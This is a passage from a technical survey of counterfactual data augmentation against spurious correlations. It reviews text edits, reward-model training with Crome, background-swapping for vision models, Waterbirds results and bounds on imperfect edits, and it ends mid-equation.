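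| Training | Original hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| With naive edits | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| With causal edits | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Testing only on the original hospital's notes would have favored the naive edits. The causal edits did better elsewhere, almost entirely because precision rose from 53% to 60%. Like other results on outside data, these don't isolate robustness to a single attribute, which here is writing style.

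### Restaurant reviews with a planted correlation

In a smaller experiment, Feder and colleagues controlled the correlation directly. They used a simple word-based classifier to predict from short restaurant reviews whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5. They selected the reviews so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. GPT-4 then rewrote reviews as if the reviewer had been more or less concise, using reviews with matching food and overall ratings as a guide.

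| Training | Edits added to 1,000 reviews | Original data | With planted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive edits | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Matched on ratings only | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Causal edits | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

For the naive edits, GPT-4 rewrote a review in the style of another chosen at random. These edits lowered accuracy with or without the planted correlation. The prompt that Feder and colleagues published instructs GPT-4 to give the rewritten review the same scores as the comparison review, which may be one reason for the drop. If they used this prompt on random pairs and kept the original labels, many of those labels would have been wrong.

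Edits matched on ratings did eight points better than naive edits even though there were slightly fewer of them, so the amount of text can't explain the gap. The causal edits did another five points better, which could be because they deliberately changed whether a review mentioned food or because there were nearly three times as many of them. Using an equal number of each kind would have separated the two explanations.

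### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

More recently, researchers have used counterfactual edits to train reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from pairs in which one answer is preferred. If people tend to prefer longer answers in the training data, a reward model may score answers highly for being long, and a language model trained with it will then write long answers whether or not the length helps. Nobody can list every spurious attribute in advance, so *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, a method that edits only the core attributes.

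A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, and the reward model is trained to score the better version higher. A filter keeps pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

When these edits make an answer clearer, they may also make it longer. To address this, Crome pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so their difference in length should not affect the score. The tie pairs serve the purpose of label-preserving edits without requiring anyone to identify length as a spurious attribute, though they aren't strictly counterfactuals, because the question changes and the answers don't.

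If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the losses for the two kinds of pair are

$$\ell_{\text{preference}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The first falls as the better answer's lead grows. The second is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training minimises their sum. (The paper's formula subtracts the tie loss, which would push tied answers apart, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.)

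RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a reward model that compares answers directly, accuracy was:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

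RRM, an earlier method, also adds training pairs, so it is a fairer comparison for Crome than ordinary training is. Across six combinations of base model and type of reward model, Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's, but Crome did worse on hard chat questions in three of the six.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, is closer to a test of invariance. It alters the same examples in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, with an overall gain of up to 9.1 points. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower in relative terms than on the first benchmark, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remains.

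Reward models trained only on improved and worsened answers were less robust than models also trained on tie pairs, whichever kind of tie the researchers tried. For one kind, they rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept the worse answer's style. Models trained with these ties did best on reWordBench, while those trained with ties that used unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

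Reward models can also choose among finished answers. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

### What stronger language models change

The editors in these experiments range from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. A current model should write more fluently than GPT-2 and get far fewer labels wrong than the 41% in Dixit and colleagues' film reviews. It is less certain how much this would help. Crome's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8% when Gemini wrote the edits and 85.2% when the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did, so the weaker editor kept about half of Crome's advantage over RRM, which scored 82.5%.

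Stronger classifiers also gain less from edits because they have less to correct. Across six out-of-distribution and challenge test sets for natural language inference, Wen and colleagues' edits raised average accuracy by 8.0 points for the small BERT model and 3.2 points for the large RoBERTa model.

Language models make it easier to produce every version of an example, as Theorem 9 requires, but only when the attribute has few values. If the attribute is whether a review mentions food, each review needs only one edit. The 2 million Boston notes have 3,500 writers, so a full set would take about 7 billion rewrites.

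Using a better language model doesn't by itself identify which attributes will relate differently to the label at deployment. Naive edits by GPT-4, a strong model in 2023, still lowered accuracy on restaurant reviews. Fluent writing also can't supply facts that are missing from the record. If A never measured a patient's blood pressure, no language model can determine what number B would have written down.

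## Do edited images stop vision models from relying on backgrounds and other shortcuts?

Edited images largely stop vision models from relying on a shortcut when researchers have planted the shortcut themselves and the edits target exactly it. In such tests, edited images have raised accuracy from below 40% to above 90%. On data from new cameras, hospitals or microphones, the gains are mostly between 2 and 15 points. They tend to be smaller for models already trained on a very large collection of images.

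### Changing the ground and keeping the animal

The simplest way to hold the animal fixed while editing an image is to use a mask, which marks the animal's pixels. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) used masks to make two new versions of each training picture. One keeps the animal and its label but replaces everything around it, for example with the background's own pixels shuffled. The other keeps the surroundings but removes the animal, using a generative model to fill the gap with more background.

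The picture without a cow has no obvious new label, so training only penalises the model for still predicting "cow". If p is the probability the model gives to the original label y, the loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\log p(y\mid x_{\text{new background}})\;-\;\log\big(1-p(y\mid x_{\text{no animal}})\big)$$

Filling only the cow's outline with new grass would still reveal the cow's shape, so in one experiment Chang and colleagues removed a whole rectangle around the object.

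Later methods need less annotation. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, had someone mark which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 pictures, which took about four hours. A small network learned from these to mark the remaining pictures. A program then cut out each bird, filled the hole it left, and pasted the bird onto a random filled background. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour worked almost as well as using a generative model. Masks that missed parts of the bird did much more harm than masks that included some background.

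In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) replaced image backgrounds using existing models for every step. One model finds the object from its class name and another outlines it. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then redraws everything outside the outline to fit a prompt such as "lake" or "forest".

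In all these methods the mask preserves pixels, some of which may need to change in a true counterfactual. For example, a cow pasted onto a beach still has green light reflected from its old pasture on its belly. A mask also can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as an animal's shape and its texture.

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, addressed the second problem by building a generator out of separate networks for an outline m, a texture f and a background b. A fixed formula combines their outputs pixel by pixel:

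$$x = m\odot f + (1-m)\odot b$$

Each network receives its own class label, so the generator can draw an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry in an underwater scene. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet give a billion combinations of shape, texture and background. The shape stays fixed if the outline network's inputs stay the same while the other networks' inputs change.

Training has to restrict each network to its own part of the image. It pushes every pixel of the outline towards fully object or fully background, and makes the texture network imitate patches from inside the object. It also penalises the background network if a separate model can find an object in its output. The results are variations on generated images, so they don't show how any particular training photograph would have looked with a different outline, texture or background.

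### Coloured digits and swapped backgrounds

The simplest test, like the one Gowal and colleagues used, has handwritten digits whose colour gives the answer away only in training. Harder versions also colour the background, or give both the digit and the background a texture. Sauer and Geiger's generator never saw the new combinations, but could produce them because it handled each property separately. The accuracies were:

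| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With ordinary generated digits | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| With counterfactual digits | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Ordinary generated digits barely helped, so the gain didn't come from having more pictures. Accuracy on digits with the old colours fell by at most 2.6 points.

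*ImageNet-9* is closer to real use because its training images are ordinary photographs, grouped into nine broad classes, with natural correlations between objects and backgrounds. The test places each object on a background from its own class or from a random class, and the *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

Sauer and Geiger cut this gap from 7.3 points to 3.3, mostly because accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%. Accuracy also fell from 95.6% to 94.2% on unaltered pictures and from 76.1% to 74.0% on the full set of 1,000 classes.

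Chang and colleagues used the same test with networks that had learned only from ImageNet-9:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Background from same class | Background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 71.0% | 51.5% |
| With objects removed | 80.5% | 68.7% | 53.3% |
| With backgrounds scrambled | 83.5% | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| With both | 81.2% | 71.5% | 58.2% |

Scrambling backgrounds led to much higher accuracy than removing objects. But it raised accuracy in every column, so the model may simply have become better at recognising objects, rather than less reliant on backgrounds. To check this, Chang and colleagues replaced each background with one from a particular wrong class and measured how much the predicted probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 points after ordinary training, 9.2 after scrambling backgrounds, 7.4 after removing objects, and 6.8 after training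 with both kinds of edit and a penalty for sensitivity to pixels outside the object. Removing objects therefore reduced reliance on the background more than scrambling did, despite the lower accuracy.

The researchers did not train on images of objects pasted onto other classes' backgrounds. The test images were made that way, so training on such images would have made the comparison unfair.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

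That concern applies to much of the work on Waterbirds, the composite pictures of birds mentioned at the beginning. Its training set contains 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever of these four groups the model handles worst:

$$\min_{y,\,c}\;P\big(h(X)=y\mid Y=y,\,C=c\big)$$

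Worst-group accuracy, like the worst group's loss, limits the error over all of 𝒫. If it is 92%, the error rate is at most 8% however the birds and backgrounds are paired. This limit does not apply to new backgrounds, such as deserts or cities.

Roder and Schweighofer compared methods on the full training set and on a version without the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was:

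| Training | Full training set | Without unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Birds pasted onto random backgrounds | about 93% | 92.2% |

As expected from the earlier comparison with reweighting, only the methods that edit images still work when the training data has no unusual pairings. With the full training set, pasting also raised average test accuracy from 93.6% to 95.0%, because the test set contains many more unusual pairings than the training data.

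Edits can lower accuracy, though, when the old correlation still holds. In Chang and colleagues' test, combining their two kinds of edit lowered accuracy on familiar pairings from 98.4% to 94.8% and raised it on reversed pairings from 76.1% to 89.6%. On these figures, the edits improve overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of the pictures at deployment have a reversed pairing.

They also tried using only the penalty for sensitivity to pixels outside the bird. With the strongest penalty, maps of the influential pixels overlapped best with the bird, but accuracy on reversed pairings fell to 72.4%. Such maps are therefore a poor substitute for testing on changed backgrounds.

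Waterbirds is a favourable test for pasting because every picture in it was made by pasting a bird onto a background. The edit repeats that process, so it comes very close to the perfect edit of Lemma 1, whereas edits to real photographs rarely do.

Where real counterexamples exist, generated ones may add little. Yadav and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. But they list 91.6% for a model trained to minimise the worst group's loss without any edits. (Roder and Schweighofer's lower figure for the same method may reflect their decision not to use group labels when choosing the point at which to stop training.)

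Yadav and colleagues first trained the network to represent two versions of the same bird similarly, a form of the disagreement penalty described earlier. Without this stage, the generated pictures gave only 89.6%. On their three datasets, the full method beat the best alternative by 0.1, 0.1 and 3.4 points.

*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports a similar pattern for ALIA, which edits images according to text descriptions. On Waterbirds, ALIA had higher overall accuracy than the other augmentation methods, but adding real images worked even better.

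### New cameras, hospitals and microphones

Natural shifts are harder to handle with edited images. Chang and colleagues also tested Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. They measured how well the model ranked the correct species above others, where guessing would score 50%. At new sites, ordinary training scored 70.2%. Training with one kind of edit scored between 68.9% and 71.9%, and the best combination of two scored 72.3%. Most of these differences are within the variation between training runs.

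One reason may be that a real background is partly useful. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that it also shows the animal's habitat. A camera may photograph an elephant in a Kenyan savanna but almost certainly not in a Guatemalan forest. If the animal is blurred or half hidden, habitat may be the best clue available. Habitat is related to species in the same way at new cameras, so it counts as a core feature here, even though it doesn't cause an animal to be one species or another.

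Other background details, such as whether there are two trees or three, don't generally predict species. But if the only savanna camera in the training set happens to have two trees in view, two trees will predict elephants. A million more pictures from that camera won't break the correlation, though more cameras would.

Gao and colleagues analyse this with a linear model and unlimited pictures from each of D cameras. Let p be the number of features that vary between cameras, and B the extra error from ignoring habitat altogether. The expected extra error, compared with the best possible model, depends on the augmentation:

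- *Generic* augmentation, such as flipping pictures, doesn't affect backgrounds. The error is at least B(1 − D/p) when there are fewer cameras than features, the same bound as without augmentation.
- *Domain-invariant* augmentation randomises everything that varies between cameras, including habitat. The error is exactly B, however many cameras there are.
- *Targeted* augmentation randomises only the misleading details. With enough cameras, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

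For example, suppose there are 200 cameras, 5 habitat features and 500 misleading features, and every feature varies ten times as much between cameras as within one. The formulas then give an error of at least 0.60B for generic augmentation, exactly B for domain-invariant augmentation, and at most about 0.06B for targeted augmentation.

These errors are averages over new cameras drawn from the same population, not worst-case errors. A model that uses habitat could still misclassify elephants if they were moved to Guatemala. Targeted augmentation leaves that risk in place to improve accuracy on the shifts that Gao and colleagues consider likely.

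For wildlife photographs, they pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. For bird sound, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the volume settings. Each experiment also had a less selective version, which used backgrounds from any camera or region. The scores below are macro F1, which gives every species equal weight:

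| New sources | No augmentation | Any background | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 30.2% | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| Microphones | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.8% |

The best of the generic and invariance methods scored 33.3% and 31.8%. Preserving habitat helped, but more than half of each gain came from simply changing the background. With real data, it was evidently better to destroy some useful information than to leave the misleading details in place. Scores also rose at familiar cameras and microphones, so these edits did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

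The largest gain was in medicine. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals may learn to use colours that indicate where a slide came from. Gao and colleagues varied the stain colours to roughly imitate slides from other laboratories, leaving the shapes of the cells unchanged. Accuracy at a new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best other method. This shift occurs naturally, but it is unusually easy to imitate by editing because it is mostly a difference in colour.

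### Letting a teacher judge the edits

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* is the approach mentioned earlier in which a teacher judges edits that change the classifier's answer, so nobody has to name the misleading attribute in advance. Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair, but hair colour and sex are correlated in 98% of its training pictures. The method has four steps:

1. Edit a picture so that the classifier changes its answer from "not blond" to "blond".
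2. Ask a teacher whether the hair actually became blond.
3. If it did, discard the edit. If the edit only made a man look like a woman, add the new picture to the training set, still labeled "not blond".
4. Retrain the classifier on the original and added pictures.

The added pictures are label-preserving edits, chosen because they expose the classifier's mistakes.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, made such edits much faster to produce. A pretrained model such as CLIP turns the picture into a vector z, and a list of directions v_k divides that vector into properties such as hair colour or sex. An edit moves z along one direction and leaves the other properties alone:

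$$z' = z + \delta v_k,\qquad \delta = -\frac{2\,w\cdot z}{w\cdot v_k}$$

Here w · z is the classifier's score, approximated as a linear function of z. This choice of δ negates the score. A diffusion model then generates the new image, reusing a noise pattern from the original to preserve details such as pose and layout. How well the method works depends on how well the directions separate the properties.

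They tested it on faces and on synthetic pictures where the label is the brightness of a small square and the background's brightness is misleading. They report average accuracy over the four combinations of label and attribute, which can hide a weak worst group:

| Training | Squares | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 74.3% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 61.3% | 73.0% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 52.1% | 77.5% |
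| Edits checked by a teacher | 91.9% | 78.3% |

The gain is huge for squares and small for faces, where several properties change together and are harder to separate.

The later and fuller study, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, limits each edit to the range of values found in real pictures. It measures success by *Gain*, the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

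$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where A is average group accuracy. Gain was 77% for squares, 36% for blond hair and 35% for tissue slides on which the hospital perfectly predicted the tumour label in training. The result for slides varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A much slower way of generating edits did better on squares, with a Gain of 91%, but worse on faces and slides.

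Here too, the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. The researchers also tried labelling each direction once by hand instead of having the teacher judge every picture. This made no difference for squares but lowered Gain for blond hair from 33% to 21%.

The same study includes a rare comparison of natural and planted shortcuts. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs of freight and passenger cars relied on the rail tracks. Correcting this raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. For two kinds of boat, the researchers planted a correlation between the label and jets of water, and correction raised accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Correction removed 58% of the error for the boats but only 22% for the railway cars. The original railway classifier had misclassified only 2 of 45 cars pictured with tracks, so even a perfect edit could have achieved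 little on those images.

### Do large pretrained models still need edits?

More data can reduce reliance on backgrounds without any edits. Chang and colleagues' ordinary networks, trained on about 45,000 images, were 51.5% accurate on ImageNet-9 images with random backgrounds. Sauer and Geiger's ordinary network, trained on all of ImageNet (over a million images), was 78.9% accurate. The networks and training methods differed somewhat, but the 27-point gap is far larger than either group's gain from edits.

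Gao and colleagues tested the effect of using a pretrained model by repeating two of their experiments with a large version of CLIP. On photographs from new cameras, targeted edits raised CLIP's score from 43.5% to 45.5%. The smaller network had gained 6.3 points from the same edits but reached only 36.5%. On tissue slides, the edits raised CLIP's accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, which eliminated more than a quarter of its errors.

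Pretraining doesn't protect against every shortcut. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests without task-specific training, a large version of CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL, a model that can follow written instructions about pictures, reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background. On generated pictures of dogs in unusual places, however, CLIP beat the researchers' editing method in three of six tests. CLIP's training data probably shows dogs in all kinds of places but may link water birds closely to water.

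A simple classifier that uses a pretrained model's features can also learn a shortcut from a biased dataset. Bender and Morik trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features to recognise blond hair, using the data in which hair colour and sex were correlated. Its average group accuracy was 55.0%, and edits raised it to 72.3%. A small network trained from scratch had started at 74.3% and gained only four points. CLIP's features contain information about both hair and sex, and either one predicts the label in nearly all the training examples. Edits are therefore most useful for a pretrained model when the new task's data contain a strong correlation that pretraining didn't break.

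## How do errors in the edits weaken the guarantee?

A few wrong edits weaken the guarantee only slightly, but a small flaw shared by every edit can eliminate it if the model can detect the flaw.

The earlier example, in which a core feature matches the label 75% of the time and an attribute matches it 90% of the time, shows both. On the augmented data, the core feature predicts the label with 75% accuracy, and the next best fixed rule has 62.5% accuracy. Each wrong copy can lower the first accuracy and raise the second by at most that copy's share of the data. The core feature therefore remains the best choice as long as fewer than 6.25% of the copies are wrong, whatever the errors are. Half the copies are unedited originals, so this means fewer than one in eight edits can be wrong.

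Suppose every edit is perfect except for a faint mark, such as slightly smoother pixels. A model that detects the mark can use the attribute to predict the label on unmarked pictures and reverse that prediction on marked ones. This rule is right 90% of the time on the augmented data, so training favors it over the core feature. Pictures at deployment have no mark, so the model follows the attribute on all of them, and in the worst case it is always wrong.

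### Edits that stop short, change too much or have the wrong label

An editor may change an attribute only partly, for instance by making green grass yellowish instead of replacing it with sand. Feder and colleagues tested such edits in a simulation with two labels, eight attribute values and 600 training examples. Each input had 10 core numbers and 300 spurious ones. A perfect edit moved the spurious numbers from the average for the old attribute value to the average for the new one, and a corrupted edit covered only part of that distance. Accuracy fell as the corruption grew, but reweighting did better only when the corruption was severe. When the spurious correlation was strong, even edits that covered only 20% of the distance on average beat reweighting.

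Partial edits don't always work this well. In the 75%/90% example, a linear model fit by least squares, with the attribute coded as −1 or +1, keeps following the attribute until the edits cover about 63% of the distance to the other value. A more flexible model could distinguish the partial edits from the originals and treat them like the marked pictures above.

Other edits change too much. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example with pictures of faces. If most of the older people in a dataset are men, an edit that makes a woman look older may also turn her into a man. A classifier that is supposed to recognise sex then trains on a man's face labeled "woman".

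This can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Waterbirds to ignore the main differences between paired pictures. When they paired pictures at random, so that the birds differed as well as the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training without pairs.

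A small edit can also change the correct label without the editor noticing. *Improving Robustness through Pairwise Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) gives the example of "This movie is great". Changing "great" to "exquisite" keeps the label, but changing "is" to "was supposed to be" reverses it. If the program keeps the original label after every small edit, it will train the model to classify "This movie was supposed to be great" as praise.

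Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones like this. Dixit and colleagues' GPT-3 edits helped even though 41% of a sample had the wrong label. If 41% of labels are wrong at random, a rule that matches 75% of the true labels matches 54.5% of the noisy ones. It is still the best rule, but its lead over guessing shrinks from 25 points to 4.5, so the model needs far more examples to find it.

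### Pictures that look generated

In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) studied what happens when generated pictures carry a recognisable trace. They balanced biased datasets with new pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, rather than with edited copies. Suppose real photographs mostly show water birds on water, and a generator adds many land birds on water. Water then suggests a water bird in real pictures but a land bird in generated ones. Edits that leave a trace cause the same problem.

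Their Theorem 1 states that no set of generated pictures can make the label independent of the background and the picture's source (real or generated) taken together. A generator can't add real pictures, so the real ones keep their old correlation between label and background.

They tested this with big and small dogs, indoors and outdoors, and with water birds and land birds. In training, 95% to 99.9% of each class had its usual background. The table gives worst-group accuracy on real pictures, averaged over several strengths of the correlation:

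| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 30.6% |
| Balanced generated pictures only | 51.2% |
| Real pictures mixed with a balanced generated set | 48.9% |
| Real pictures mixed with generated ones that fill the small groups | 59.5% |
| Real pictures first, generated ones afterwards | 59.6% |
| Generated pictures first, real ones afterwards | 72.6% |

Training on a mix of real and generated pictures worked better than training on real pictures alone, so the traces didn't cancel the whole benefit. But training on the generated pictures first and then the real ones worked much better than mixing them. Each stage uses pictures from only one source, so a trace can't help predict the label. Maps of the pixels that influenced the mixed models suggest that these models did use such traces. In some generated pictures, the maps highlight a dog's paw that has three toes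 instead of four.

Another remedy is to treat real and generated pictures as separate groups, then train for the worst group or balance the groups in some other way. For models trained on real pictures plus a balanced generated set, this raised worst-group accuracy, averaged across three datasets, from 52.6% to 69.0%. Training in two stages reached 70.3% without using groups.

### A bound for imperfect edits

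Feder and colleagues' Lemma 2 puts a limit on the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{P_\perp}(h)\;\le\;\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} d\big(\hat{P}_c,\,P_c\big)+\lambda_{\text{aug}}$$

The left side is the classifier's error when attribute and label are unrelated, and R̂_aug is its error on the augmented training data.

The square-root term allows for chance in which N original examples were sampled. With 10,000 patients and δ = 5%, it is 1.7 percentage points. This term is large enough for a classifier chosen before looking at the data. A classifier trained on the same data needs either a larger term or testing on patients who weren't used in training.

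In the next term, P̂_c is the distribution of the generator's versions with attribute value c, and P_c is the distribution of the true counterfactuals. The *total variation distance* d is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If caregiver c would mention blood pressure in 90% of notes but the generator mentions it in 60%, the distance is at least 0.3.

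The last term, λ_aug, accounts for a mismatch between what works on the edits and what works on true counterfactuals. The paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, it is the extra error that the best classifier on the augmented data makes under P⊥, where attribute and label are unrelated. In the appendix, which contains the proof, it is the sum of h\*'s errors under P⊥ and on the augmented data, where h\* is the best classifier under P⊥.

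The bound can be false with the first definition. Suppose the core feature matches the label in 75% of real notes, but the generator uses the label to make them match every time. With balanced labels, each value of the core feature is as common as before, so the distance is 0. The same classifier is best on both real and augmented notes, so the mismatch is also 0. With enough data, the bound therefore limits this classifier's error on real notes to almost 0%, but its actual error is 0% on augmented notes and 25% on real ones.

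The appendix's definition avoids this because it gives a mismatch of 25%. But it makes the bound loose for noisy tasks. In the same example with perfect edits, the mismatch is 25% + 25% = 50%, and the bound allows an error of 75% for a classifier whose actual error is 25%.

The bound is also useless when it exceeds 100%, which can happen because of a harmless quirk in the generated notes. Suppose there are eight caregivers and every generated note ends in a double space, which real notes never do. Seven of the eight versions of each note are generated, so the average distance is at least 7/8. If the error on the augmented data is 25%, the bound is at least 112.5%, even if spacing doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. The proof uses a smaller distance, which counts only differences that the available classifiers can detect. That distance would be 0 here if none of them could detect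 the extra space.

Comparing the joint distributions of notes and labels, instead of the distributions of notes alone, gives a simpler bound with no mismatch term. The classifier's expected error under P⊥ exceeds its expected error on the augmented data by at most the distance between the two joint distributions, which is at most the share of wrong copies. The figure of one edit in eight comes from this reasoning.

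Both bounds concern P⊥, and the worst-case error can be up to K times as large.

More data shrinks the sampling term but leaves the effect of bad edits unchanged. In Feder and colleagues' simulation with a strong correlation, accuracy with imperfect edits levelled off as the training set grew to about 2,000 examples, while reweighting kept improving and overtook the edits that covered 20% of the distance. The best result, 84.9%, came from edits that covered 30% of the distance. A classifier that used only the core features reached 93.4%.

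### Two counterfactuals that fit the same data

To calculate the distance in Lemma 2, one would need to know the true counterfactuals. Observed data alone can't supply them, as a small example from Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, shows. A hidden number U lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A variable T is 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and affects an outcome. When T = 1, the outcome is U. When T = 0, consider two possible mechanisms:

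$$\text{outcome} = U - 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{outcome} = -U$$

Both mechanisms spread the outcome evenly between −1 and 0, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Suppose T was 0 and the outcome was −0.2. Under the first mechanism, U was 0.8, so the outcome with T = 1 would have been 0.8. Under the second, U was 0.2, so the outcome with T = 1 would have been 0.2.

The example has no hidden common cause, and the direction of causation is known. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the data do determine the counterfactual if the outcome is a single number that always rises with a single hidden number. They also show that with several hidden numbers, the data cannot determine the counterfactual without further assumptions. Pan and Bareinboim similarly prove that neither labeled images nor a known causal graph is enough to determine how an edited image should look. They therefore ask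 the user to say which features an edit must preserve.

Training on the average loss doesn't require every counterfactual to be right. The risk under P⊥ depends only on the distribution of versions for each combination of label and attribute value. If two sick patients' rewritten notes were swapped, the training data would be the same. Individual errors matter more for methods that compare an example with its own edit, such as the disagreement penalty.

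A hidden common cause is more dangerous, because it makes even these distributions wrong. Feder and colleagues assume that patients' records include every common cause. Suppose that half of all patients with some condition are severely ill, nobody records severity, and caregiver B sees 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. 80% of B's notes will then describe severe illness. A generator that imitates B will also describe 80% of patients as severely ill, but the correct share is 50%, the share B would report if B saw everyone. Comparing the generated notes with B's real notes won't reveal the error, because the two match.

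Image generators can copy a correlation in the same way. If 95% of the 3s in a dataset are red, a generator that learns to draw 3s from it will make most of them red. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, point out that generators which draw a requested class need data without the correlation. They therefore trained theirs only on the examples that broke it. In their digit datasets, colour or texture usually matched the digit, and digits from 0 to 4 were thin while the rest were thick. The test data had none of these correlations. The last column is for recognising hair colour in photographs where it correlated with sex:

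| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Extra copies of examples that break the correlation | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| Sauer and Geiger's generator | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 72.9% |
| CycleGAN | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| Conditional GAN | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
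| Conditional diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

Most of the generators gave worse results than ordinary training. Only the diffusion model beat the simple method of copying the unusual examples, by up to 17 points. Sauer and Geiger's generator had worked very well in their own tests with coloured digits but did poorly here, possibly in part because it has no separate control for thickness.

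The conditional GAN and the diffusion model made the same kind of edit, changing the digit and leaving the other attributes to chance. The 45-point gap between them on textured digits therefore comes from the quality of the generators. But a diffusion model trained on public images has correlations of its own, so not every diffusion model will work. When Qraitem and colleagues left sex out of their prompts for smiling and unsmiling faces, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion didn't generate men and women equally often.

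### Ignoring the directions in which pairs differ

Bai and colleagues designed *noisy counterfactual matching* for imperfect edits. It uses pairs of inputs for which the minimax predictor would give the same output. Researchers can make these pairs with an editor, or collect them by X-raying the same patient on two machines or imaging the same sample with two microscopes. If only the instrument differs within a collected pair, nobody has to name the spurious attribute.

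Suppose the classifier is linear with weights θ, and the two members of pair j differ by the vector δⱼ. The predictions are equal if

$$\theta^{\top}\delta_j = 0$$

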